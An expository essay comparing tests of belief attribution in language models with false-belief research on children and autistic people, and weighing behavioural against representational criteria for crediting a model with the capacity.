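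Earlier parts of the model must also compute the divergence signal from different kinds of facts. In one story, Alice dyes her hair and either avoids her friend Jennifer or phones to tell her about it. To answer correctly, the model has to treat the phone call as updating Jennifer's belief. In the photograph task, it has to use when someone took the picture. The resulting signal is similar, but for beliefs, computing it requires some knowledge of how people find things out. Sahin and colleagues didn't locate this step, and they leave open the possibility that the model has processes specific to belief.

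The argument for competence is better on the question of mechanism. If the signal varies correctly with whether Alice's belief is out of date, and the answer depends on that signal, then the model tracks her belief in the sense used here. Its answer is then not a case of missing tracking, even if the same heads also handle photographs. The objection about photographs concerns range, meaning whether the model still succeeds when beliefs and photographs behave differently.

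The experiments cover little of that range. They use three story templates, each with one change and one character whose belief is in question. If Alice missed the truck's second move and Bob missed both, a signal that only indicates "out of date" would not be enough, because the model would also need to track who believes what. The lookback account describes character labels that could do this, and Sahin and colleagues suggest that the two mechanisms may work together, but they didn't test stories with several believers or with a character who corrects an outdated belief.

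A story about Noor could include both tests. Someone photographs the pitcher before the swap, which Noor and a second barista both miss. Noor then looks into the pitcher, but the second barista does not. A model that can attribute beliefs should now answer "almond milk" for Noor and "oat milk" for the second barista and the photograph. If the divergence signal changed only for Noor, and patching it changed only the answer about her, the shared mechanism would be doing what belief attribution requires.

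## How psychologists judged the same mismatches in children and autistic people

Psychologists observed both mismatches in people long before anyone tested a language model. Some young children look towards the right place in a false-belief story and then give the wrong answer, which suggests that they have an understanding of belief that their answers don't show. Some autistic people answer such questions correctly but struggle in everyday social situations, which led some researchers to suspect that they reach the answers without the usual understanding. Researchers still dispute both cases, and several findings that once seemed to settle the question about children have failed to replicate.

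### Children who look in the right place

In 1994, Wendy Clements and Josef Perner acted out a story like the one about Maxi's chocolate for children aged 29 to 54 months. When the character came back for the object, an experimenter wondered aloud where she would look, without asking the child anything, and the researchers recorded where the child looked. *False-belief understanding in 2.5-year-olds* (Scott, He and colleagues, 2012) reports that 88% of the children aged 35 months or older looked at the original location, where the character would expect the object to be. Of the younger children, 77% looked at the object's real location.

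The children also had to answer a direct question. More than half of those between 3 and 4½ failed to name the original location, even though children of that age looked at it, according to Zimmer's *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (2025).

Later experiments from the same group gave less consistent results. In one, 71% of children aged 43 to 47 months looked mainly at the original location, but only 26% of those aged 34 to 42 months did. In another, with children aged 29 to 55 months, 62% did so in one condition and 53% in a similar one, where chance is 50%. Scott and colleagues suggest that either toddlers' success on these tasks is fragile or slight changes in procedure can make the tasks much harder.

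### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence

Bloom and German (2000) argued against treating the false-belief task as the test of theory of mind, partly because passing it takes more than an understanding of belief. A child also has to follow the story, remember both locations, understand the question and resist saying where the object really is. Three-year-olds also do badly on the photograph task, so part of their difficulty with the belief task must have nothing to do with minds.

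Their second reason is that theory of mind includes much more than reasoning about false beliefs. Children who fail the task still understand a good deal about what people want, intend and know. For example, one-year-olds more readily help an adult who doesn't know where something is than one who does. A child who fails a false-belief task could lack only one part of theory of mind.

If Bloom and German are right, a wrong answer is weak evidence of whether a child understands belief. Researchers who think children understand belief even when they answer wrongly therefore need separate evidence, and many have looked for it by making the task easier.

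### Lighter tasks for toddlers

In an experiment by Setoh and colleagues, 2½-year-olds heard a story about Emma, who puts an apple in one of two containers. While she is gone, her brother takes the apple away. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* explains how this design reduces two demands on the children. Because the apple is no longer in either container, they don't have to resist pointing to its real location. They also get two practice questions that begin with "where", which they answer by pointing to a picture. When asked where Emma would look for her apple, the children pointed to the correct container more often than chance.

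But a child could get this right by pointing to the container the apple was in last, without considering Emma. If Ethan had first moved the apple to the other container and then carried it off, this strategy would have failed.

Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, blame a different demand, the *curse of knowledge*, which is the tendency to let one's own knowledge influence judgements of what a less informed person thinks. This tendency is especially strong in young children. They tested 230 children aged 3 to 6 and found that the younger ones were as likely to pass as the older ones when the task didn't require them to overcome this bias. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, instead emphasises pragmatics, meaning a child's grasp of what the experimenter wants to know.

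Researchers who agree that the task masks young children's ability disagree about how it does so. The disagreement can't be settled with Setoh's story, because carrying the apple away removes the tempting wrong answer and also leaves the child not knowing where the apple is.

Scott and colleagues avoided direct questions. They read 28 toddlers, about 2½ years old, a story in which Emily hides an apple and Sarah moves it. The last line, "Emily is looking for her apple", appeared with two pictures, one of Emily searching the original container and one of her searching the one that now held the apple. When Emily had missed the move, the children spent about 67% of their looking time on the picture of the original container. When she had watched the move, they spent about 67% on the other picture, so a preference for one container can't explain both results. Each condition had only 14 children,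 though the researchers repeated the false-belief result with another 14.

### Infants and the failed replications

Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon (2005) made the best-known claim of early competence, based on a study of 15-month-olds. The infants watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. The toy then changed location, leaving the actor with either a true or a false belief about where it was. When the actor reached into a box, the infants looked longer if the reach didn't fit the actor's belief. Onishi and Baillargeon interpreted the longer looking as a sign that the infants had expected the actor to reach into the other box.

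Two years later, Victoria Southgate and colleagues measured where 25-month-olds looked before an actor reached for a ball. A puppet put the ball in one box, moved it to another and then took it away. The actor saw the ball change boxes in one condition and missed it in the other, so always looking at the ball's first location, or always at its last, would be wrong in one of the two. Most of the 20 children looked at the box where she should have expected the ball. In *False-belief understanding in infants* (2010), Baillargeon, Scott and He cited a range of studies suggesting that children already attribute false beliefs in their second year.

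Other laboratories then tried to repeat the experiments. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce Southgate's result, both with 48 children aged two to three and with 78 children of the same age as those in the original study. Kampis and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children using the original films, and two of the original authors took part. Only about half of the children looked at the right place in advance, even when predicting the actor's reach required no reasoning about belief.

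If children don't anticipate the actor's reach in the simple case, researchers can't tell from where they look in the false-belief case whether they understand belief. Kampis and colleagues conclude that an important piece of evidence for theory of mind in infants can no longer be used, but they make no claim about whether infants have it.

Kaltefleiter (2022) reports a larger study with a similar task that tested the same 185 children at ages two, three and four. The children did better than chance in one false-belief condition and worse than chance in the other. This pattern could arise if children ignored the character and always looked at the same location, such as the last place the object had been.

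Zimmer cites two failed replications of Onishi and Baillargeon's study, and a review of 65 published and unpublished studies in which partial and failed replications outnumbered successful ones. Positive results have continued to appear. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), toddlers watched helpers open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. If the helpers had not seen the toys being moved, the toddlers preferred the helper who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be.

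#### A test in dozens of laboratories

To resolve the conflict, researchers on both sides formed a consortium called ManyBabies 2. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The researchers started with the simpler question of whether people's gaze depends on whether a character knows something, and did not test false beliefs.

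In the films, a bear chases a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches this move or is away and sees neither hiding place. It then enters the tunnel, and the film freezes for four seconds. Zimmer, a member of the team, includes the full manuscript in the dissertation, and its fitted models imply these shares of looking time at the exit nearest the mouse:

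| | Bear knows where the mouse is | Bear doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults behaved as predicted, and even tended to expect an ignorant bear to come out on the wrong side. Contrary to the prediction, toddlers looked more at the mouse's side when the bear did not know where the mouse was than when it did. The data favoured a model with this difference over one without it by a factor of about 21, although the evidence from toddlers' first looks was much weaker.

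The researchers suggest several ways the task could have hidden any understanding toddlers had of what the bear knew. When the bear was ignorant, more time had passed since the mouse first hid, so toddlers may have forgotten the first hiding place. They may also have been too busy following the mouse. While it changed boxes, toddlers mostly watched it, whereas adults often looked back and forth between the two animals. The bear's back also remained visible while it was away, so toddlers may not have realised it couldn't see.

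All of these explanations came after the results, and the team calls them speculation. The data don't yet support any of them over the possibility that toddlers of this age don't use what the bear knows to predict where it will go.

### Three interpretations of early success

One view is that infants can attribute beliefs, and that older children fail direct questions because answering requires other skills. This explains why children do better on less demanding tasks. Rakoczy, in a handbook chapter on implicit theory of mind, describes a pattern that is harder to explain on this view. From about age four, children begin to pass direct tests that look very different, and those who pass one tend to pass the others. If each test required a different extra skill, children should start passing them at different ages. Defenders can reply that the tests require the same extra skill, such as holding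 back what one knows, but then they have to show that this skill is what changes at age four.

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two systems for tracking what others think. One develops early and works quickly but is inflexible. The other develops later, along with language and self-control, and can handle beliefs of any kind. On this account, an infant could use the first system to pass a test that measures where they look, but still lack the second system, which they would need to answer a direct question about someone's belief.

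This account can be tested because it predicts particular errors. The early system should track where someone last saw an object but struggle with beliefs about identity, such as when a character doesn't realise that a red toy and a blue toy are one toy seen from two sides. Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy (2017) found that young children succeeded only on implicit tasks that didn't require this kind of understanding. *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*, however, reports that 14-month-olds' searching in a box varied with what another person believed about an object's identity. The disagreement is unresolved.

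Infants might be relying on simpler cues than beliefs. They might expect a person to search where that person last saw something, or look longer at whatever is new in a scene. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that some tasks require only distinguishing knowledge from ignorance. *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports that after 16-month-olds had watched one actor form a belief, they expected a newcomer who had seen nothing to act on it too. This is a more direct problem for the claim of early understanding, because a child who understands beliefs should know that they belong to particular people.

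The failed replications make looking tests poor evidence that infants understand false beliefs. The tests are also poor evidence that infants don't, because in several studies children didn't anticipate even simple actions. The evidence that 2½-year-olds understand false beliefs comes more from the lighter tasks, which mainly need controls that rule out simple preferences for a location.

### Right answers by another route

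Typical children can also pass false-belief tasks without fully understanding belief. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* discusses four- and five-year-olds, some of whom pass the standard task but fail true-belief tasks and modified false-belief tasks. They may be following the rule that someone who doesn't know will get it wrong. This rule gives the right answer to a false-belief question when there are two locations, but when there are three, it leaves two wrong ones to choose from. A five-year-old might also fail a true-belief question because the answer seems too obvious to be what the adult wants. That failure would be a performance error, even though it looks like a lack of competence.

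Psychologists have argued longest about such cases in autism. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith showed children a puppet play in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. Most autistic children said that Sally would look in the box, whereas most typical children and most children with Down's syndrome chose the basket. Leslie and Laila Thaiss (1992) later found that autistic children who failed such tasks usually passed the photograph task. This suggested that trouble following the story or setting aside an object's present location did not fully explain their failures.

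Yet in every study some autistic children passed. Francesca Happé (1995) pooled earlier results and found that typical children had an even chance of passing at a verbal mental age of about four, while autistic children reached an even chance only at a verbal mental age of more than nine. Dermot Bowler (1992) had shown that adults with Asperger's syndrome did as well as comparison groups on harder stories about what one person believes about another's beliefs. One interpretation is that autistic people who pass work out the answer through language and deliberate reasoning, which would work well in a test but be too slow for a conversation.

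Atsushi Senju and colleagues seemed to confirm this in 2009 with a version of Southgate's film. Autistic adults who passed the verbal tasks did not look ahead to where the mistaken actor would reach, whereas other adults did. Clements and Perner had found the reverse in children, who looked to the right place but gave the wrong answer.

Zimmer describes several reasons to doubt this interpretation. In a later experiment, autistic adults looked ahead like everyone else once they had seen how the scene ended. Another team found no difference between the groups on an implicit task. The original evidence also depends on a looking test that has proved unreliable in children and given mixed results in non-autistic adults.

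Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau argued more broadly in 2019 that key findings of a theory-of-mind deficit in autism had failed to replicate, that task scores didn't predict autistic traits or social interaction, and that scores on different tasks weren't consistent with one another. If so, someone's difficulties in conversation can't show that they answered a belief test correctly without understanding beliefs, because those difficulties could have many other causes.

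Even if some autistic people do use another route, it matters what the route is. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, imagine a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass the mirror test, in which an animal or child has to notice a dot on its own forehead in a reflection, but it wouldn't recognise itself. An adult who works out that Sally must think the marble is still in the basket, because she didn't see it move, is reasoning about a belief, even if slowly.

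### What a case for masked competence needs

The successes and failures in this research suggest four rules for anyone who claims that a wrong answer hides an ability:

1. **Name the demand.** "The task was too hard" can excuse any failure. "Toddlers didn't realise that the bear's view was blocked" is a claim that a new film could test, for example by putting a screen in front of the bear.
2. **Vary that demand and nothing else.** Setoh's story reduced several demands at once and also made a simple strategy successful. A good change leaves the need to reason about belief in place and doesn't point to the answer.
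3. **Predict who will improve, and on what.** Children with better self-control tend to do better on false-belief tasks, but this could be because self-control helps them to express an understanding of belief or because it helps them to acquire one. If it only helps with expression, the children with the least self-control should gain most when the task no longer requires it.
4. **Replicate the result, including the simple case.** Kampis and colleagues learned most from the trials that required no reasoning about belief, because these revealed that the test itself wasn't working.

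A recent study of a different ability illustrates the third and fourth rules. Earlier researchers had changed a four-container task and found that two-year-olds did better at telling a container that certainly held a reward from one that only might, which suggested that the original task had masked their ability. *Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (2026) reproduced the improvement but found none when it made the same changes to a simpler three-container task that tests the same distinction. With more trials, the advantage on the four-container task also disappeared. Without the three-container task, the initial improvement would have looked like convincing evidence of hidden competence.

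### Where the comparison with a probe breaks down

A language model that answers wrongly while its activations carry the right belief resembles the child who looks at the old location and names the new one. But looking is something the child does, and whatever process moves her eyes has already turned information about the story into an expectation about a place, without training on the correct answers. With a probe, the researcher uses labelled examples to link activations to beliefs, and the information may never affect the model's behaviour.

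Researchers' choices also affect gaze data. The ManyBabies team chose a four-second window and drew areas around the two exits. Southgate's team analysed only children who had looked ahead correctly in a practice trial. These choices can distort a result, but unlike training a probe, they don't use the belief labels to search for a pattern. A closer equivalent of a probe would be a classifier trained on recordings of a child's brain activity to predict what a character believes. The closest equivalent of gaze in a model is a second output, such as its next-word probabilities.

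Researchers can test a probe on thousands of stories, while a toddler may sit through only one or two gaze trials. But it is easier to mistake a repeated probe test for a replication. Running the same probe on the same model and stories will give the same numbers again, so it can't reveal that the first result was luck, as testing new toddlers can. A real replication needs new stories and, if the claim is general, new models.

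## Counting mismatches under behavioural and representational criteria

Two researchers could disagree about whether a model can attribute beliefs even if they agree on its answers, on what a probe recovers from its activations and on which internal states the answers depend on, because they could be applying different criteria. A *behavioural criterion* is based only on what the model does across situations, while a *representational criterion* also requires suitable internal states. Each has a weaker and a stronger form.

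### Four criteria

Let $B(f)$ be a model's both-correct score when a tester asks about beliefs in way $f$, and let $\tau$ be a pass mark chosen in advance. $\tau$ should be well above the 25% to 50% that a model can score while ignoring the character.

- *Success on the test*: $B(f_0) \ge \tau$ for one standard way of asking, $f_0$.
- *Success across fair ways of asking*: $B(f) \ge \tau$ for every $f$ in a varied set that includes new stories as well as new wordings. A way of asking is fair if the right answer still depends on the character's belief, the question doesn't give that answer away, and answering takes no unrelated skill.
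- *Decodable tracking*: a probe recovers the character's belief in new stories, in both versions of a pair, and does better than a classifier that uses only surface cues.
- *Tracking that produces the answer*: the model has such a state, and changing it changes the answer to the one that its new content predicts.

One wrong answer about Noor isn't enough for a verdict under any of these criteria, so the verdicts below are for a model that shows the mismatch regularly.

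| Criterion | Right tracking, wrong answer | Right answer, missing tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the test | Lacks the capacity | Has the capacity |
| Success across fair ways of asking | Lacks it, unless the failed format was unfair | Has it if the success survives new stories and wordings |
| Decodable tracking | Has it | Lacks it, if the search was thorough |
| Tracking that produces the answer | Lacks it, unless the same state produces right answers under fairer conditions | Lacks it, if the search was thorough |

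The two weak criteria lead to opposite conclusions about both mismatches. The two strong criteria mostly lead to the same conclusion, because a good probe result or a good score on one test isn't enough to meet either. Their results clearly differ only for a model that answers correctly under any fair way of asking but has no internal state that tracks the belief.

Here is how three models from the earlier experiments do:

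| Criterion | Mistral-7B | OLMo 2 13B, asked what a character "thinks" | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the test | Fails, with 31% both-correct | Fails on pairs (at most 19%), despite 94% on false-belief items | Passes, with over 90% on each version |
| Success across fair ways of asking | Not shown, though some replies named the right belief beside the wrong letter | Not shown, with 44% to 54% both-correct for "goes to get" | Unknown, since the test used three story templates |
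| Decodable tracking | Weak evidence | Not tested | Heads respond to whether a belief is out of date, though nobody trained a belief probe |
| Tracking that produces the answer | Not shown, since the protagonist direction had almost no effect | Not tested | Good evidence, for the signal that a belief is out of date |

The OLMo model seems to answer correctly without tracking beliefs internally, but researchers have measured only its answers. It would fail on pairs regardless of what a probe showed.

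### Can a model know better than it answers?

The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that language models, unlike people, have no gap between competence and performance. People know how to put one clause inside another, but they struggle with a sentence like "The milk the barista the customer called poured spilled" because their working memory is limited. With more time, they often succeed. Katzir gave GPT-3.5 a sentence of this kind, and it replied that the sentence made no sense. It gave the same reply when he told it to think for longer. He concluded that language models fail because of flaws in their competence.

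If he is right, a wrong answer about Noor is never a sign of hidden competence, no matter what a probe recovers. But his argument depends on the fact that extra time didn't help the models of 2023.

Extra time does help some later models. Millière and Rathkopf point to theoretical work showing that a transformer can't solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass from input to output. Written reasoning gives it more passes. They also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal computation without writing anything. It was given a sentence to complete about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions it ranked "jars" above "glow sticks", and after more it ranked "glow sticks" higher. Its weights didn't change, so its wrong first answer looks like a failure of performance by Katzir's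 own test.

We can say that a model has an ability even if it needs written reasoning to use it, just as we say that a student can do a sum with pen and paper. The objection that written reasoning makes the model a larger system applies equally to the student. A better objection is that extra computation doesn't always help. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing, it corrected some of its answers about nested beliefs but got others wrong that it had previously got right. We therefore have to show that more time fixes the particular failures in question.

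Katzir was arguing against the use of language models as theories of how people know language, so any large difference from people matters to his argument. But a model could be a poor theory of human belief attribution and still be able to attribute beliefs.

Firestone describes the general problem as one of machines that match people's accuracy but also fail in ways that people don't. Some of these failures reflect a deep difference in capacity, while others are superficial. Millière and Rathkopf describe three causes of superficial failure in language models: limits on computation, *task demands* and *interference*.

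Their example of a task demand is a comparison in which people did better than models on deeply nested grammar. The people had instructions, training and feedback, while the models had only the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Interference occurs when a model has learned a good method but another process disrupts it. Researchers have seen this in small transformers trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock). The networks had already learned a general method, but memorised answers lowered their scores on new problems until later training removed the memorisation. If Mistral tracks the character's belief but a stronger signal about reality determines its answer, as proposed, that would also be interference.

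### When an obstacle excuses a failure

The main objection to attributing hidden competence to a model is that it can excuse any wrong answer. If a model answers "almond milk", its defender can say that reality distracted it, and if removing the distraction doesn't help, the defender can propose another. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, accept that the distinction between competence and performance applies in both directions, but they warn that any claim about a performance limit needs independent support. Otherwise people can use such claims just to protect a theory from contrary evidence. They add that researchers rarely provide this support even for claims about humans.

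A defender can answer this objection by naming the obstacle in advance and proposing a repair that targets it, as the studies of children suggest. Such a claim can turn out false. In the steering experiments, the claim that reality was outweighing the character's belief gained much more support in Mistral-7B than in DeepSeek-7B, so it was not compatible with every result.

It is harder to decide whether an obstacle is separate from the ability. For Millière and Rathkopf, a demand is auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability and the failure comes from parts of the system that don't contribute to its normal successes. Picking the right letter clearly qualifies, but setting reality aside is a less clear case, because one could argue that keeping a belief apart from a conflicting fact is exactly what a false-belief item tests. On that view, a model that can't do this lacks the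 ability, rather than being held back by an obstacle.

Researchers have had the same argument about analogies. Some models could complete letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet but did much worse in a scrambled one.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly. People also have to keep track of positions, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, but doing so disrupts them less. So whether a demand is trivial depends on the system being tested.

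For beliefs, patching could help show whether the model works out Noor's belief but then answers with what is actually true, or never works out her belief at all. In the first case only, the failure would lie outside the part of the model that works out beliefs.

### A machine that looks up every answer

The two strong criteria give different results for a model that always answers correctly without tracking beliefs. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) makes the best-known case that a system can behave as if it has a capacity that it lacks. In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit within a fixed time. A machine searches the list for a conversation that begins like the current one and types out the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block holds that it would have no intelligence of its own. *Psychologism*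 is his name for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it.

This view doesn't require human-like processing. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but have very different psychological mechanisms. He writes that denying they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". Similarly, one can deny that a lookup table attributes beliefs without requiring Qwen's attention heads to work like a human brain.

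A lookup table for belief stories would be impossibly large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ strings of 100 words, and the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. No real model contains such a table, so success across many new stories is strong evidence of more general processing, even if Block is right that success and processing are different things.

Real shortcuts more closely resemble another program Block discusses, Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, which looked for keywords such as "father" and replied with stock phrases. It could fool people who chatted with it briefly, but anyone who set out to explore its abilities soon found its limits. A model that responds mainly to the word "thinks" has the same weakness, which true-belief items expose.

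Block's machine also shows a gap in the representational criteria. A machine that answers from a table of belief stories has to find the entry for Noor's story, which contains "oat milk". A decoder with access to that entry could recover her belief, and replacing the entry with one from another story would change the answer to match. A careless researcher could conclude that the machine tracks beliefs and uses them.

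The table has no part that researchers could move into another story without changing the rest of that story. But they could copy a belief router into a different story, and that story then supplied the belief to report. Such experiments are much better evidence of general processing than experiments that copy a finished answer.

A later critic rejected Block's conclusion, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its processing, disqualifies it. If so, a demanding enough behavioural criterion could be sufficient.

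### Matching people's answers or their computations

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute about language models comes from treating two questions as one. When people see an action $A$, they infer a mental state $M$ by some computation $f$. A model given the same action infers $M'$ by a computation $f'$. The first question is whether the answers match ($M = M'$), and the second is whether the computations match ($f = f'$). Most favourable findings concern answers, while most unfavourable ones come from altered stories meant to reveal the computation, so both sets of findings could be correct.

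Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about computations, because theory of mind allows so many kinds of behaviour that no test could cover them all. They also worry that a model's scores could improve without its method improving. For example, a multiplication program that consists of a lookup table could add an entry whenever it gets a problem wrong, which would raise its score without changing its method. A company that trains its model on each published failure could produce the same illusion of progress, so they recommend testing open models whose weights don't change.

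Matching human computations is a stricter requirement than any of the four criteria, and nobody can yet apply it with confidence because psychologists disagree about what $f$ is. People may reason backwards from actions to mental states, using something like a theory of how mental states cause actions. They may instead imagine what they would do themselves, or infer mental states directly from visible features.

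Millière and Rathkopf reject the requirement. They use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its strategy differs from ours. They judge competence by how general and flexible the method is, so a network with a general method for addition can add, even if people use another method. Neither they nor Hu and colleagues would say that a network with a table of memorised sums can add, so the two groups disagree about methods that are general but not human.

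Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct may have such a method, since the same heads handle beliefs, photographs and code. Millière and Buckner suggest a reason for caution that doesn't assume human methods are the only good ones. In people, other evidence supports belief tests, including evidence that theory of mind emerges early, is specific to agents and can vary independently of general intelligence. They think claims about models may need comparable support. Qwen's shared heads provide no evidence that its method is specific to agents, though competence may not require a dedicated mechanism.

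### Predicting people and responding to them

A model could also identify a belief correctly and then not use it. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal theory of mind*, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional theory of mind*, the ability to adapt rationally to them. They argue that benchmarks mostly test the literal kind.

In their simplest experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move. They measure functional theory of mind as *regret*, the reward that the model misses by not playing the best response:

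$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the model's reward in round $t$ and $r_t^{*}$ is the reward for the best response. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so playing at random gives an average regret of 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues also calculated the regret a player would have if it responded rationally to the model's own predictions.

| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
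|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that learns from a table of past rounds | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2-70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2-70B almost always predicted the opponent's move correctly, but played barely better than random. A missing prediction can't fully explain such failures. Even with the opponent's next move in its prompt, Llama-3-70B had a regret of 0.238, well above that of the simple program, which had to work out the move without being given it.

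The DeepSeek model showed the opposite gap, playing well despite poor predictions. But a player can beat an opponent that never changes by repeating whatever won last time, without any view about the opponent. When the opponent's moves depended on the model's own, as in tit for tat, the model's regret rose to 0.906. Playing well against a simple opponent is therefore weak evidence that a model attributes anything to that opponent.

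Functional theory of mind is still a behavioural criterion, but it covers more behaviour than answering questions. Riemer and colleagues say it requires no internal model of the other agent, because they want to define the ability separately from any way of achieving it. Predicting that Mary will pay for the mouldy chips would count as literal theory of mind. A functional test would put the model in the scene and see whether it warned her. *DialToM* (2026) builds on this distinction with separate tasks for interpreting a conversation and forecasting how it will continue.

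A model that fails to adapt may still be able to attribute beliefs to others, just as someone who watches people and never acts can. But the failure does show that the model's answers are a poor guide to how it would behave as an agent. Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is enough for some uses in which the model supplies insights and a person decides.

### What an internal state needs

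Representational criteria require a standard for which internal states count as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* a standard for a model's own beliefs about the world. They look at internal states partly because the usual methods for eliciting human beliefs don't work on language models. For example, researchers can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive money and may not care about it.

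Their four conditions also make sense for beliefs that a model attributes to a character:

| Condition | For the model's own beliefs | For its tracking of Noor's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects the model should know about | The probe is right when the story settles what she believes |
| Coherence | They are consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings | If she believes the milk is oat, the probe doesn't also indicate that she believes it isn't |
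| Uniformity | One decoding method works across subjects | The method also works for Maxi's chocolate and Ed's keys |
| Use | The model uses the state to determine its output | Changing the state changes what the model says or does about Noor |

Accuracy alone isn't enough. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined a probe that seemed to detect whether a model believed a statement. When they added statements containing "not" to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It had picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data. Coherence alone is also too weak, since "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as "this is true".

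All four conditions are matters of degree. Mistral's state for the protagonist's belief meets the accuracy condition moderately well and the use condition poorly, at least in the direction that Zhu and colleagues tried. Its uniformity is uncertain because the best evidence of transfer between story collections comes from the joint probe, which may not detect belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a condition for the researcher's benefit. A model could track beliefs in a piecemeal way that no single decoder captures, so a lack of uniformity is a good reason to distrust the probe on new stories but a weaker reason to deny that the model tracks beliefs.

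Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that a representation can produce reliable failure, although some philosophers connect representation with successful behaviour. A traveller who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will keep getting lost, even though the map still represents the city.

A model could therefore track a belief correctly but answer wrongly for two reasons. If changing the tracked belief from oat to almond milk reliably changes the answer from almond to oat, the model uses the tracked belief in reverse. If the answer doesn't change, the model may not be using the tracked belief. Both models would get the same score, but the case for hidden competence is stronger for the reversed one, because a single correction would fix all its answers.

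### States that never reach the answer

The main objection to representational criteria is that the information in an idle state explains nothing about what the model does, because the model never uses it. Millière and Buckner compare such information to ripples on a pond. If you throw in block letters that spell a word, someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. If Noor's belief is decodable only in this sense, decodability is too weak a criterion for tracking.

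One reply is that the state may guide other behaviour. A model might answer "almond milk" when asked what Noor believes, but continue the story with her telling the customer that the drink contains oat milk. The state would then help explain the continuation but not the answer. This is plausible because, in the experiments with coloured objects, separate directions controlled the colour that a model reported and the person it chose.

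The reply that the state "may do something somewhere" is too vague to test, as is the excuse that "something may have got in the way" of a right answer. A researcher should list the other outputs in advance, such as how the story continues, what Noor does next and whether the model warns her, and then change the state and check each one. If an output changes as the new belief predicts, the state has a role in producing it. If none of them do, the objection stands for that state, unless other components are compensating for the change.

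Success on this test would still show only that the model uses Noor's belief for some purposes, even though it can't report that belief when asked. A researcher interested in how the model writes stories would count that as belief attribution, but it wouldn't make the model's answers to belief questions any more reliable.

### Different verdicts for different purposes

A user who depends on a model's answers and a scientist who wants to explain them may reasonably count the same mismatch differently. Hu and colleagues allow for this, and think a developer may want the strictest test available, with all its complications, if the model could cause emotional or physical harm in its intended setting. A wrong answer harms the user whether the model misunderstood the belief or the word "transparent". A scientist, however, should prefer a "pure" test that isolates the ability being studied.

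Even for users, the verdict depends on what they ask. Suppose that 90% of the beliefs someone asks about are true, or that all of them are false. Using the accuracies for single items gives:

| System | 90% true beliefs | Only false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% right | 33% right |
| OLMo 2 13B, asked what a character "thinks" | 26% right | 94% right |
| A program that always reports reality | 90% right | 0% right |

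The two models' scores come from different stories and formats, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that average usefulness is a poor criterion for belief attribution, because a program that ignores beliefs would score highest in the first column. It can also be a poor criterion for the user. If Noor's customer has a nut allergy, the rare case in which Noor is wrong about the milk matters most.

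Mistral may track the belief internally, which doesn't help this customer but could be very useful to a developer. A small correction might be enough if the model already tracks the belief, whereas a model that doesn't probably needs further training. A scientist would want to know about the tracking regardless of the fix, because it bears on how the model arrives at its wrong answers.

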